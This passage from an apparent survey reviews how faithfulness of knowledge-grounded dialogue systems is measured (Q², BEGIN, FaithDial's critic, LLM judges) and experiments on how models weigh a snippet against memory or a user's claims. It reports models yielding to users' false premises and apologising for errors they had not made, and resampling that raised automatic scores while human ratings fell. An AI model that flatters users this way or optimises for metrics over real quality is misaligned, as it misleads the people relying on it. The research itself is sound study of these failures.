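An entailment classifier is meant to compare meanings instead of words. Rashkin and colleagues use RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, with further training on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by humans. The classifier takes the snippet as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Rashkin and colleagues count a reply as supported only if the classifier predicts entailment.

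In principle this catches a missing "not", but dialogue replies differ from the sentences in MNLI. The premise doesn't include the user's question, so the classifier has to label "no, it was michael boehm" without the context that shows what "it" refers to. A reply may also combine a supported fact with a greeting or an opinion, but the classifier gives the whole reply one label.

Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, proposed checking a reply one phrase at a time, through question generation and question answering. The procedure has six steps:

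1. A parser marks the names and noun phrases in the reply. In "coffee is very acidic", it marks "coffee".
2. A question-generation model writes a question whose answer is that phrase, such as "What is very acidic?"
3. A question-answering model tries to answer the question from the reply itself. If it doesn't return the original phrase, Q² discards the question. Q² also discards questions with "I" or "you" as the subject and those containing "my" or "your", so as to ignore opinions.
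4. The question-answering model then tries to answer from the snippet. It can also predict that the snippet contains no answer. Here the snippet describes coffee as *slightly* acidic, and the model finds none.
5. Q² compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1, and a missing answer scores 0. In all other cases an entailment classifier compares them, with the question attached to each for context. Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and a neutral verdict scores the word overlap between the answers.
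6. The average over all questions is the reply's score. If no question survives, Q² applies the entailment classifier to the whole reply and assigns 1, 0.5 or 0.

The comparison in step 5 lets "LA" match "Los Angeles". The questions also show where a low score comes from. One system's reply was that giant pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species", though its snippet described the panda as a conservation-reliant vulnerable species. Q² generated the question "What are they reliant on?", found "conservation" in the snippet and scored the answer 0, whereas word overlap would have rated the reply highly.

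To test the measure, three of the researchers labelled 1,088 Wizard of Wikipedia replies from two dialogue systems as consistent or inconsistent with the snippet. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.85). With a cut-off of 0.5, Q² matched their labels for 77.3% of replies, compared with 65.3% for the entailment classifier alone. The researchers chose the cut-off arbitrarily, so tuning it might have improved the result. Q² was more often too strict than too lenient, rejecting about a third of the consistent replies and passing about 13% of the inconsistent ones.

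Some of these errors come from small talk that gets past the filters. One system told a user, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." The snippet supported the second sentence, but one of the two questions Q² generated was "What is purple?", with the answer "my favorite color", which didn't match the snippet. This problem is probably bigger than the labelled sample suggests, because the researchers left out consistent replies that were pure small talk. Q² found no usable question for 6–8% of the labelled replies, but for about 20% of randomly chosen ones.

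Q² would probably fail on the grill example too. "Yes" and "no" aren't noun phrases, so it wouldn't generate questions from them. It would mainly check the name and the places, which match the snippet.

Honovich and colleagues also tested how well Q² ranks whole systems. They simulated systems by drawing sets of labelled replies in which 5% to 25% were inconsistent, then correlated each measure's average score with the human labels. The correlation was 0.98 for Q², 0.92 for the entailment classifier, 0.88 for word overlap with the snippet and 0.31 for BLEU against the snippet. A measure can misjudge more than a fifth of individual replies and still rank systems almost perfectly, because its errors average out.

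That works only if the errors are about equally common in every system. All the simulated systems drew their replies from the same pool, so they differed in how often they were inconsistent but not much in style. Real systems may differ in how much they paraphrase, how long their replies are and how often they make small talk. If a measure is sensitive to one of those differences, averaging over more replies won't remove the error.

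### The false cues BEGIN exposed

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* tested measures on a wider range of replies. Its benchmark, BEGIN, contains 12,288 replies from four models (GPT-2, T5, DoHA and T5 with control tokens), each trained separately on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Three annotators labelled each reply as fully supported, not fully supported or generic, and the benchmark uses the majority label. About 70% of the replies were not fully supported.

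The researchers tested eight kinds of measure, all comparing the reply with the snippet. BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and F1 count shared words. BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT use pretrained language models to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. The other two were Q² and entailment classifiers. Supported replies usually had the highest median score, but the score ranges of the three labels overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them. On the similarity measures, generic replies such as "I don't know about that" had lower median scores than unsupported ones. Someone choosing between systems by those scores could therefore prefer one that invents facts to one that admits it doesn't know.

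Copying was the most serious false cue. The researchers divided replies by density, the average length of the passages a reply copies from its snippet. On every scored measure, unsupported replies that copied heavily averaged higher scores than supported replies that paraphrased. The classifiers also tended to accept unsupported replies that reused the snippet's words. Among the paraphrased replies, only Q² still clearly separated supported from unsupported ones.

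All the measures also gave higher scores to Wizard of Wikipedia replies than to CMU-DoG and TopicalChat replies, whatever the label. Within CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, supported and unsupported replies received almost the same scores. The researchers suggest snippet length as the cause, since the snippets in those two datasets are roughly eight to ten times as long. For word overlap, part of the effect comes from how F1 is calculated. A 15-word reply copied entirely from a 27-word snippet has an F1 of $30/42$, or 0.71. If the snippet has 271 words, the same reply has an F1 of $30/286$, or 0.10, although it is just as faithful. That explanation doesn't apply to the classifiers, and the datasets also differ in topic and style, so length may not be the whole cause.

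No classifier exceeded an F1 of 46% averaged over the three labels, whereas individual annotators matched the majority label with a precision above 95%. The test was somewhat unfair to ordinary entailment models because it treated their "neutral" label as equivalent to "generic". A claim that the snippet neither supports nor rules out is neutral in natural language inference but unsupported in BEGIN, so a classifier could be right by its own definitions and still be marked wrong. The researchers also trained classifiers on 8,000 examples made for BEGIN's labels. They produced the unsupported replies by swapping names or verbs in the snippet, negating human replies or pairing replies with the wrong snippet. The best of these classifiers reached 45.9%, compared with 34.6% for the same model trained on MNLI, so the mismatch in labels was only part of the problem.

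### Where FaithDial's measures disagree

FaithDial made it possible to train a classifier on real examples of unfaithful dialogue. Dziri and colleagues trained RoBERTa, given the snippet, to distinguish 14,000 wizard replies that annotators had labelled as hallucinated from 20,000 faithful ones, some original and some rewritten. They call this classifier a critic, and a system's critic score is the percentage of its replies that the critic flags as unfaithful. The critic was 86.5% accurate on held-out examples of the same kind. On BEGIN it scored 71.6, compared with 61.1 for a model trained on MNLI.

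Dziri and colleagues then scored several versions of T5 with the critic, Q² and snippet F1, and had three people judge 200 replies from each version. Control tokens are labels in the input used to request a faithful style, and InfoNCE is an extra training objective that contrasts faithful replies with hallucinated ones.

| Training data | Model | Snippet F1 | Q² | Critic flagged (%) | People found hallucinated (%) |
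|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 | 61.7 | 75.2 | 46.5 | 55.8 |
| | T5 with control tokens | 65.2 | 76.2 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
| | T5 with loss truncation | 65.0 | 79.4 | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| FaithDial | T5 | 59.2 | 79.5 | 4.3 | 23.2 |
| | T5 with control tokens | 62.2 | 81.5 | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| | T5 with loss truncation | 59.1 | 80.2 | 4.0 | 24.2 |
| | T5-InfoNCE | 55.8 | 80.9 | 1.4 | 19.9 |

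T5 with control tokens trained on Wizard of Wikipedia has the highest snippet F1, and T5-InfoNCE has the lowest. But people found hallucinations in 44.2% of the first model's replies and 19.9% of the second's. This is probably because FaithDial's rules barred workers from copying segments of the snippet, so models trained on their replies learned to paraphrase it, which lowers their snippet F1, as one would expect from BEGIN.

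The critic ranks those two models correctly but greatly underestimates how often T5-InfoNCE hallucinates. It agrees closely with people on the model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia (45.2% against 44.2%). For T5-InfoNCE, it flagged 1.4% of replies, or about three of every 200, whereas people found hallucinations in about 40 of every 200. Disagreement among the raters can't explain this gap, because their agreement was above 0.9. The critic's figure is also implausible because people found hallucinations in 5.6% of a sample of FaithDial's rewritten replies, so the model would have to hallucinate at a quarter of the rate found in its training data.

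The gap may exist because the critic and the model learned from the same source. Most of the critic's faithful examples were replies that FaithDial's workers had rewritten, while its unfaithful examples were all original wizard replies. The critic may therefore have learned to recognise the workers' style as well as faithfulness, and a model trained on FaithDial imitates that style even when it gets a fact wrong. Dziri and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results on other datasets are consistent with it. On CMU-DoG, the critic flagged 95.5% of replies from a T5 trained on that dataset and 21.8% from a T5 trained on FaithDial. People found hallucinations in 68.4% of the first model's replies and 48.4% of the second's. The FaithDial model did better on both measures, but its advantage was 74 points according to the critic and 20 points according to people.

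Q² has the opposite problem. Training plain T5 on FaithDial instead of Wizard of Wikipedia raised Q² by only 4.3 points, while the hallucination rate measured by human raters fell by 32.6 points. Dziri and colleagues suggest that Q² may not be robust to partial hallucinations. This is likely because Q² averages over questions, which hides one bad claim among several good ones. It also discards questions about "I" and "my", so it misses much of the personal disclosure that FaithDial's raters count as hallucination.

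### Newer detectors

Since then, researchers have mostly trained detectors that work on any kind of text with a source document. One of the strongest is *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a document and a claim, writes an explanation, and then labels the claim as faithful or hallucinated. A claim counts as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document.

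To train FaithLens, Si and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, write reasoning, an explanation and a label for claims in public datasets. They discarded an example if the label was wrong, if the explanation didn't make the correct label more probable for the model they were training, or if the example didn't help with a varied set of other cases. They trained FaithLens on the remaining examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which it tried out answers and earned one reward for a correct label and another if its explanation enabled a weaker model to reach the correct label too.

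On 12 test sets, FaithLens reached an average macro-F1 of 86.4 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, its earlier reasoning model o3 scored 82.1, and MiniCheck, an earlier specialised detector, scored 80.7. The lead over GPT-5.2 is negligible, but checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

These scores aren't comparable with the much lower 46% on BEGIN. FaithLens had two labels to choose from instead of three, and other researchers had cleaned its test sets of ambiguous and mislabelled examples. The sets cover summaries, answers based on retrieved text and multi-step fact checking, but don't include Wizard of Wikipedia, BEGIN or FaithDial. FaithLens hasn't been tested on replies like "yes, he did it by michael boehm", or on facts surrounded by small talk.

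### Language models as judges

Many recent papers use a general chat model as the judge instead of a specialised detector. The prompt contains a rule, the snippet, the reply and usually the conversation, and the model generates a verdict, often with a short reason. The verdict therefore depends heavily on how the prompt defines the task.

*Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* uses a Claude model to judge FaithDial replies. The judge's prompt requires support for every factual claim and permits filler without factual content. It also counts broken or repetitive text as hallucination, even if it adds no facts, so less fluent replies would be scored as less faithful. The prompt includes the gold response, which could sway the judge even though the rule on support doesn't list it as a valid source.

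A TopicalChat prompt in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) defines "groundedness" much less strictly, as whether the reply uses the given fact. A reply that uses the fact would pass even if it also added invented claims. This definition is closer to informativeness than to faithfulness, so "groundedness" scores from language-model judges in two papers can measure different things.

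Agreement between LLM judges and people is moderate at best in the dialogue studies. In *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2025), kappa between GPT-4o and human raters was mostly above 0.24 and reached 0.55 in some cases, while agreement among the human raters was generally above 0.5. GPT-4o's agreement with people was lowest on Wizard of Wikipedia, probably because it gave short replies low marks for informativeness. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) lists length among the known biases of such judges, along with answer order, style, familiarity and a preference for the judge's own output.

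The problem persists with a newer judge. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluated a university chatbot that answers policy questions from retrieved documents. On a groundedness scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave its replies an average of 1.63 and GPT-5.4 gave them 1.67. The averages were close, but kappa on individual replies was only 0.40, so the judge and the raters often disagreed about which replies were grounded. As with Q², the judge may be good enough to estimate a system's overall score but too unreliable to decide whether to show a user a particular reply.

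Judges may do better when they assess one sentence at a time. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judges' labels with those of one annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Labels from the best judge, Qwen3-32B, differed from the annotator's on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and those from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, differed on up to 29%. However, summaries, unlike dialogue, contain little small talk, and because there was only one annotator, some of the differences may be human error.

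### The case for simple measures

Given the problems with elaborate measures, simple word counts are worth considering. Rashkin and colleagues had people rate 100 replies from each of six systems on a scale from 1 to 5, then correlated the ratings with automatic scores for the same replies. Faithfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with lexical precision, 0.68 with entailment and 0.67 with lexical recall. Lexical precision also takes very little computation, needs no trained model and gives the same result every time.

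This is consistent with BEGIN. People rated the six systems between 2.48 and 4.64 for faithfulness, and the more faithful systems also reused more of the snippet's wording. In a set like that, copying is a good predictor of support. BEGIN compared replies with similar amounts of copying, which removes much of copying's predictive value, and FaithDial produced models that were more faithful while copying less. Lexical precision is therefore a reasonable check when two versions of a model paraphrase about equally, but a poor one when a new method changes how much the model paraphrases, as many methods do.

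None of the measures correlated with relevance or fluency; every coefficient was between −0.04 and 0.05. The fluency result means little, because all six systems averaged 4.99 or 5.00, which left almost no variation to predict. The relevance result is more plausible, because a reply can copy the snippet and still be irrelevant. The reply that recited a sentence about mountain biking to someone with no sense of balance has a lexical precision of 100%, since every word in it comes from the snippet. Rashkin and colleagues therefore recommend reading these scores alongside other ratings of quality.

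The measures also become less trustworthy once a system optimises for them. Rashkin and colleagues added resampling to control tokens, so that the system draws new replies until one passes the automatic checks or it reaches a limit. For T5, adding resampling raised the share of replies that the classifier labelled as entailed from 89.0% to 94.0% and lexical precision from 84.3% to 85.0%, but human ratings of faithfulness fell from 4.64 to 4.42.

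## Experiments that change the snippet or the conversation

To find out whether a model used the snippet or had memorised the fact, an experimenter can change the snippet. Comparing the reply with the original snippet can't distinguish the two. Suppose the snippet dates the first Tour de France to 1903. The experimenter changes the year to 1911 and leaves the question, the conversation history and the instructions alone. If the model now replies "in 1911", the date almost certainly came from the snippet, but if it still replies "in 1903", it answered from memory.

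An experiment that changes the snippet has to keep everything else fixed, because a reworded question or a longer history can also change the reply. Deleting the snippet is a weaker test than altering it. If the reply stays the same after deletion, the model didn't need the snippet, but it may still have used it when it was there. Changing what the user asks tests whether the model uses the conversation. If the reply stays the same, the model wasn't responding to the user.

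Most experiments of this kind use question answering, where a short answer usually shows which source the model followed.

### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts between passage and memory automatically:

1. They selected questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place.
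2. They replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset. In one example, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany.
3. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage.
4. They asked the question again with the changed passage, and recorded whether the model gave the original answer, the substitute or something else.

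With $p_o$ for the share of original answers and $p_s$ for the share of substitutes, the memorisation ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A model that kept the original answer 20 times in 100 and gave the substitute 50 times would have a ratio of 20/(20 + 50), or 0.29. The ratio leaves out the other 30 answers, which can be worse than either. When an edited passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", one model answered "the oiled bird". Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers and found that almost half were made up and did not appear in the passage.

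They tested T5 after training it on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% on new questions with new answers. The last ratio may be low only because the model had no remembered answer to fall back on. Step 3 checks that the model can answer with the passage, but not that it knows the answer without it.

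Larger models kept the original answer more often. On the two sets with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% in a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. It also rose when the training passages were less relevant. A model that often sees passages without the answer during training apparently learns that it can ignore them. Models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia might learn the same thing, since many of its gold responses take little or nothing from the snippet, but this experiment didn't include dialogue.

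The edits themselves cause some of the disruption. People judged 84% of the edited passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a name with an alias, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", the model gave a different answer at least 15% of the time, although nothing in the passage contradicted what it had learned in training.

### What makes a model switch to the passage

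In later work, models followed false passages far more often. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) describes having ChatGPT write new evidence for a false answer instead of editing one name. In its example, the evidence names Jeff Dean instead of Demis Hassabis as DeepMind's chief scientist. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models that saw only such a passage adopted its answer about 96% of the time. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) concludes that models in the earlier work kept their original answers because the substitutions were crude. That is plausible, because after a swap the rest of the passage still fits the original answer. But the earlier study used T5 models trained for question answering and the later one used general chat models, so the difference in models may also have affected the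 results.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false claims, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about them. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more likely in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

Coherence may not explain all of that increase. In Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered the rate in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, by up to 28 and 39 points respectively. The wording of the question had an even larger effect. In Qwen3-14B, the rate of memorised answers differed by 95 points between a plain question and an incomplete sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". A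 result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model weighs its sources in general.

Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed that larger models tend to keep memorised answers more often, though model families differed widely. They also tested how each model answered without the false sentence. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name any of the book authors in the test, so when they gave a false author, they had no memorised answer to override.

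Jeripity Venkata tested more recent chat models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each prompt contained one sentence with a false answer. In a second condition, the model first answered from memory and saw the false sentence in the next turn. Jeripity Venkata also ran a smaller test of 100 questions, instructing the model to use its own knowledge and warning it that the document might contain errors. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

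| Model | Sentence alone, obscure facts | Sentence alone, well-known facts | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
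| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When instructed to use only the document, all five models did so almost every time. The change after the first answer is more worrying for a dialogue system, because a model that has already stated a fact from memory seems less likely to correct it when a later snippet disagrees. However, the second turn opened with the words "New source disagrees", which may have made the models less likely to use the snippet. DeepSeek's figures are low partly because it gave neither answer in about a quarter of those turns.

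The models also answered many questions incorrectly without any document, with accuracy ranging from 39.6% for DeepSeek to 62.0% for GPT-5.5. On those questions, a model that accepted the false sentence was not abandoning a correct answer, so the word "conflict" doesn't quite fit.

In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) address this problem by measuring a model's knowledge before adding the passage. They sample 100 answers to 20 paraphrases of each question, since a single answer may not show that another was almost as likely. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is nearly the same for a model that divides its answers 45–45–10 among three options and one that divides them 60–20–20, but the first has two competing answers and the second has a clear favourite.

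A series of statistical tests then checks whether most answers are invalid, whether the rest look like random guessing, which options the model favours, and whether one of them is clearly ahead. The tests assign the model's knowledge one of five statuses: consistent and correct, consistent and wrong, absent, split between several answers that include the correct one, or split between several that don't.

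Xiao and colleagues applied this to nine models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and four question sets. Adding passages that were true and contained evidence for the answer raised the share of consistently correct knowledge in every model and every dataset. The gain was largest on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, and smallest on a set of cancer-treatment questions. Sometimes a passage made things worse. On the Google searches, for example, the passages left the Gemma models guessing more often, probably because they were long. Rewriting the passages as summaries with the features that had helped most, and making them look more credible, raised the rate of successful updates by 4.3% on average.

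### Whether a model should follow a false snippet

These experiments use false passages, but researchers disagree about how a model should respond to them. *TokenMem* (2026) counts a model as faithful when it follows a deliberately false science or medical passage, even if its reasoning acknowledges the conflict. The argument for this view is that a model's memory goes out of date. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final would have Argentina as the champions in its memory, and a snippet reporting Spain's win is useless if the model answers from memory anyway.

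*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) argues that a model should not always follow the document it is given. Search systems can retrieve bad pages, as when Google's AI summaries told people to put glue on pizza, and a model should not repeat them when its own answer is correct. The paper also points out that a model can pass a test containing only false documents by ignoring every document. Tests with only true documents have the opposite flaw, since a model can pass by following every document. A fair test therefore has to count both following false documents and ignoring true ones as errors.

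ClashEval tests models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question comes with a document in which the answer is either correct or altered, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. The table covers cases where either the model's own answer or the document was right.

| Model | Followed a false document although its own answer was right (%) | Kept its own wrong answer although the document was right (%) |
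|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 5.7 |

All six models erred far more often by trusting a false document than by rejecting a true one. Whether they should trust documents less depends on how often the documents are wrong. If answers that matched neither source also count as errors, Claude Opus failed in 9.9% of cases with a correct document and 41.5% of cases with a false one. By a rough calculation from these figures, a system that always repeated the document would make fewer mistakes than Claude Opus if the document was wrong in fewer than about 14% of cases where the two sources disagreed. A company's own refund policy is probably wrong less often than that, but pages from an open web search may not be.

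Models rejected documents more often when the altered value was far from the truth, but the answers they gave instead could still be wrong. In one question about the drug olanzapine, the correct maximum daily dose was 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted a document that listed 45 mg. When the document listed 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to its own answer of 20 mg, which was also wrong.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested both errors in a newer model, GPT-5.2, using multiple-choice questions. They first established which answer the model believed, then showed it passages that agreed or disagreed. When they told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradictory one and 33.7% with a plausible one. When they told it to use only the passage, its accuracy was still about 31 points lower with an implausible contradictory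 passage than with an agreeing one. So the same model was swayed by text it should have ignored and held back by beliefs it should have set aside. ("Accuracy" here means obeying the instruction. The plausible passages came from datasets in which a question can have several acceptable answers, so they weren't necessarily false.)

GPT-5.5 did much better in Jeripity Venkata's test, adopting the false answer only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The tests differed as well as the models. A single sentence is easier to dismiss than a realistic passage, and only Jeripity Venkata's prompt is known to have warned that the document might contain errors.

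Prompting and training have not removed the trade-off so far. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that models either ignored the context or relied on it too much, and did so across prompts and after fine-tuning. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) treats misleading text and outdated memory as separate settings. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes current methods as biased towards either the context or the model's memory.

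In conversation, a model can report both what the snippet says and where it disagrees, which it can't do in a test that accepts one answer. For example, it can say "this article gives 1930, though I think it was 1903". Under FaithDial's definition the second half is a hallucination, so training or scoring a model on that definition doesn't reward adding it. When a system's documents are trusted, following them strictly is still simpler and probably safer. But faithfulness scores alone would also reward a model for repeating the errors in unreliable documents.

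### Which parts of a longer text models use

A model can also follow a snippet in some places and neglect it in others. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) study this in *Lost-in-the-Later* with a framework called CoPE. They gave models up to 50 short factual sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to write about the topic. GPT-4o split each response into "atomic" sentences of one fact each. An entailment model compared these with the source, and a sentence that scored above 0.7 counted as contextual knowledge. The contextual knowledge score is the percentage of atomic sentences above that threshold.

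CoPE labels everything else as parametric knowledge, although some of it may be inferences or errors. A contextual label also doesn't prove that the model used the text, since the model may have memorised the same Wikipedia article.

To separate the two, Tao and colleagues swapped the names in 20 source sentences for each of 20 topics, making all of them false. These are the English scores:

| Model | True text | False text |
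|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 55.3 | 52.9 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 49.6 | 46.3 |

Models are unlikely to have memorised the altered facts, so most of the contextual sentences probably came from the text. This assumes that the entailment model can detect a changed name, but Tao and colleagues validated it with sentences from unrelated topics, which are much easier to reject than the near-copies that classifiers misjudged on BEGIN.

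CoPE also divides the source into quarters and measures how much of each quarter reaches the response. In all six models and in English, Spanish and Danish, the first quarter contributed the most and the last the least, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Tao and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether this happens because Wikipedia articles tend to open with the most important facts. They shuffled the source sentences for 450 questions, and the distribution changed by only about 5%, which shows that position matters in its own right.

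The effect is likely to matter more for the long snippets of CMU-DoG and TopicalChat than for the single sentences of Wizard of Wikipedia. But a one-sentence reply can't draw on every part of a long snippet, and Tao and colleagues asked for general accounts of a topic rather than replies in a conversation. They say they haven't tested CoPE extensively on conversation.

The low scores of the two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are weaker evidence because these are different models from the other four and had twice the token limit. With 50 source sentences, asking Llama 3.2 90B to think step by step raised its contextual knowledge score from 70.5 to between 73 and 75. But its responses were much shorter and conveyed less of the source, so in that experiment reasoning reduced informativeness more clearly than faithfulness.

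### From question answering to dialogue

The swaps in ClashEval, *Task Matters* and the work of Longpre, Fouilhé and their colleagues all used question answering, as did KScope. There seems to be no well-known repeat of the entity-swapping test on Wizard of Wikipedia, FaithDial or a similar dialogue dataset, although a lesser-known one may exist. *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) uses a similar idea, a hypothetical version of the task in which the dialogue has less direct influence on the reply, but does so to reduce hallucination rather than to measure which source a model follows.

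Repeating the experiment with a dialogue model would need a different measure. If the snippet says 1911, the model might reply that the race has grown a lot since then, without mentioning a date. The memorisation ratio would not count that reply, because it contains neither the original answer nor the substitute. Researchers would have to report how often replies mention either version of the fact, as well as which version they give.

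Dialogue researchers have also changed the conversation while keeping the snippet the same. In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) first removed the conversation history from FaithDial's test set. They tested GODEL, a model pretrained on dialogue, which they had then trained on FaithDial. Its overlap with the gold response, measured by BLEU, fell from 15.5 with the full history to 14.3 with only the last turn and 13.1 with no history. FaithDial's critic flagged 0.3% of replies as unfaithful with the full history and none without it, so the model scored better on faithfulness when it couldn't see what the user had said.

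Ghaddar and colleagues attribute this to two artefacts of how workers rewrote FaithDial's replies. First, most of the replies can be produced by paraphrasing the snippet, so earlier turns rarely help a model predict them. Second, when workers followed FaithDial's rule about admitting ignorance, they then presented the snippet anyway. A model can learn both patterns without inferring what the user wants.

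Their test set, CHARP, makes those habits fail. It has 2,160 examples based on FaithDial conversations, and each snippet contains one relevant fact and one distracting fact. Half of the examples are hard, and each has an easy version that differs only in the user's last turn. In one hard example, the user mentioned earlier that their favourite colour is red and now asks which fruit is their favourite colour. In the easy version, they ask which fruit is typically red.

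People then judged the replies. The models in the first three rows were trained on FaithDial, and the others had only three examples in the prompt. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns are for the hard set.

| Model | Correct, easy | Correct, hard | Restated the whole snippet | Gave only the irrelevant fact | Answered but added unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 23 | 10 | 49 | 20 | 0 |
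| GODEL | 21 | 13 | 36 | 31 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 36 | 27 | 35 | 19 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 26 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 37 |
| Mixtral, prompted | 71 | 64 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 66 | 56 | 6 | 1 | 13 |

The trained models almost never added unsupported facts, but most of their replies failed the user. FaithDial's critic missed these failures. Because it is given only the snippet and the reply, it flagged 0.6% of GODEL's replies on the hard set but 16.0% of CHARP's own gold responses. Researchers who relied on it would have preferred the model's bad replies to the correct ones.

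Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that training on FaithDial makes models lose the ability to take the conversation into account, but the scores support a narrower claim. Trained models also did badly on the easy set, where the last turn contains everything they need. Having to use earlier turns lowered their scores by only 8 to 13 points. Much of the failure probably comes from having to choose between two facts, which FaithDial's snippets rarely require. After training, Llama-2-7B also gave more correct replies than with prompting alone, although it recited irrelevant material far more often.

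### When the user contradicts the snippet

A user can also be wrong about something the snippet makes clear. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, tested this in three-turn conversations about neighbourhoods in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi. The model received a brief of computed facts about each area, such as its population, density and shops, and was told to give the brief priority and not contradict it. The first two questions were straightforward, but the third contained a false premise. In Chicago, for example, the brief listed four convenience stores and no supermarket, but the user praised the supermarkets within an easy walk.

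Perez ran 16 model configurations ten times on each city. A reply earned one point for rejecting the premise with evidence from the brief and half a point for hedging, so the maximum was 30.

| Model family | Score out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 22.5–23 |
| Qwen3 | 10–20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 2–6.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 1–4 |

These failures occurred even though the models had read the brief correctly. Llama-3.1-8B said in its first two answers that the brief listed no supermarket, then accepted the user's supermarkets in eight of ten conversations. Gemma-3-12B read the Chicago brief accurately, but in six of ten conversations it apologised for an error it hadn't made. Model size was a poor predictor of score, since the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, outscored every Gemma 3 and Llama model.

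Resistance also depended on how directly the brief refuted the user. Across all models, scores averaged 65% of the maximum in Chicago, where the model only had to detect that something was missing, and 14% in Hanoi. In the Hanoi case, the user said that hardly anyone lives in the Old Quarter because it is a commercial area. The brief gave a figure of 7,131 residents but also included a general caution that resident counts can be low in commercial districts, which many models used as evidence for the user's claim.

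Perez also used Claude Fable 5.1 to separate supported from unsupported claims. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 85.0% of 2,203 claims, and less often on the third question. Five of the models could answer with or without a reasoning stage, so Perez could test the effect of reasoning without changing the weights. Reasoning made answers take 2.6 to 4.6 times as long and changed the share of claims correctly drawn from the brief by at most 2.5 points. Resistance to the false premise improved in the two smallest Qwen3 models but fell from 20.5 to 17.5 in the largest. Four of the five models were smaller models from the same family as the Qwen3 235B that scored so low in CoPE, which makes it less likely that reasoning by itself caused that score.

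## Studies of how models weigh the snippet against memory internally

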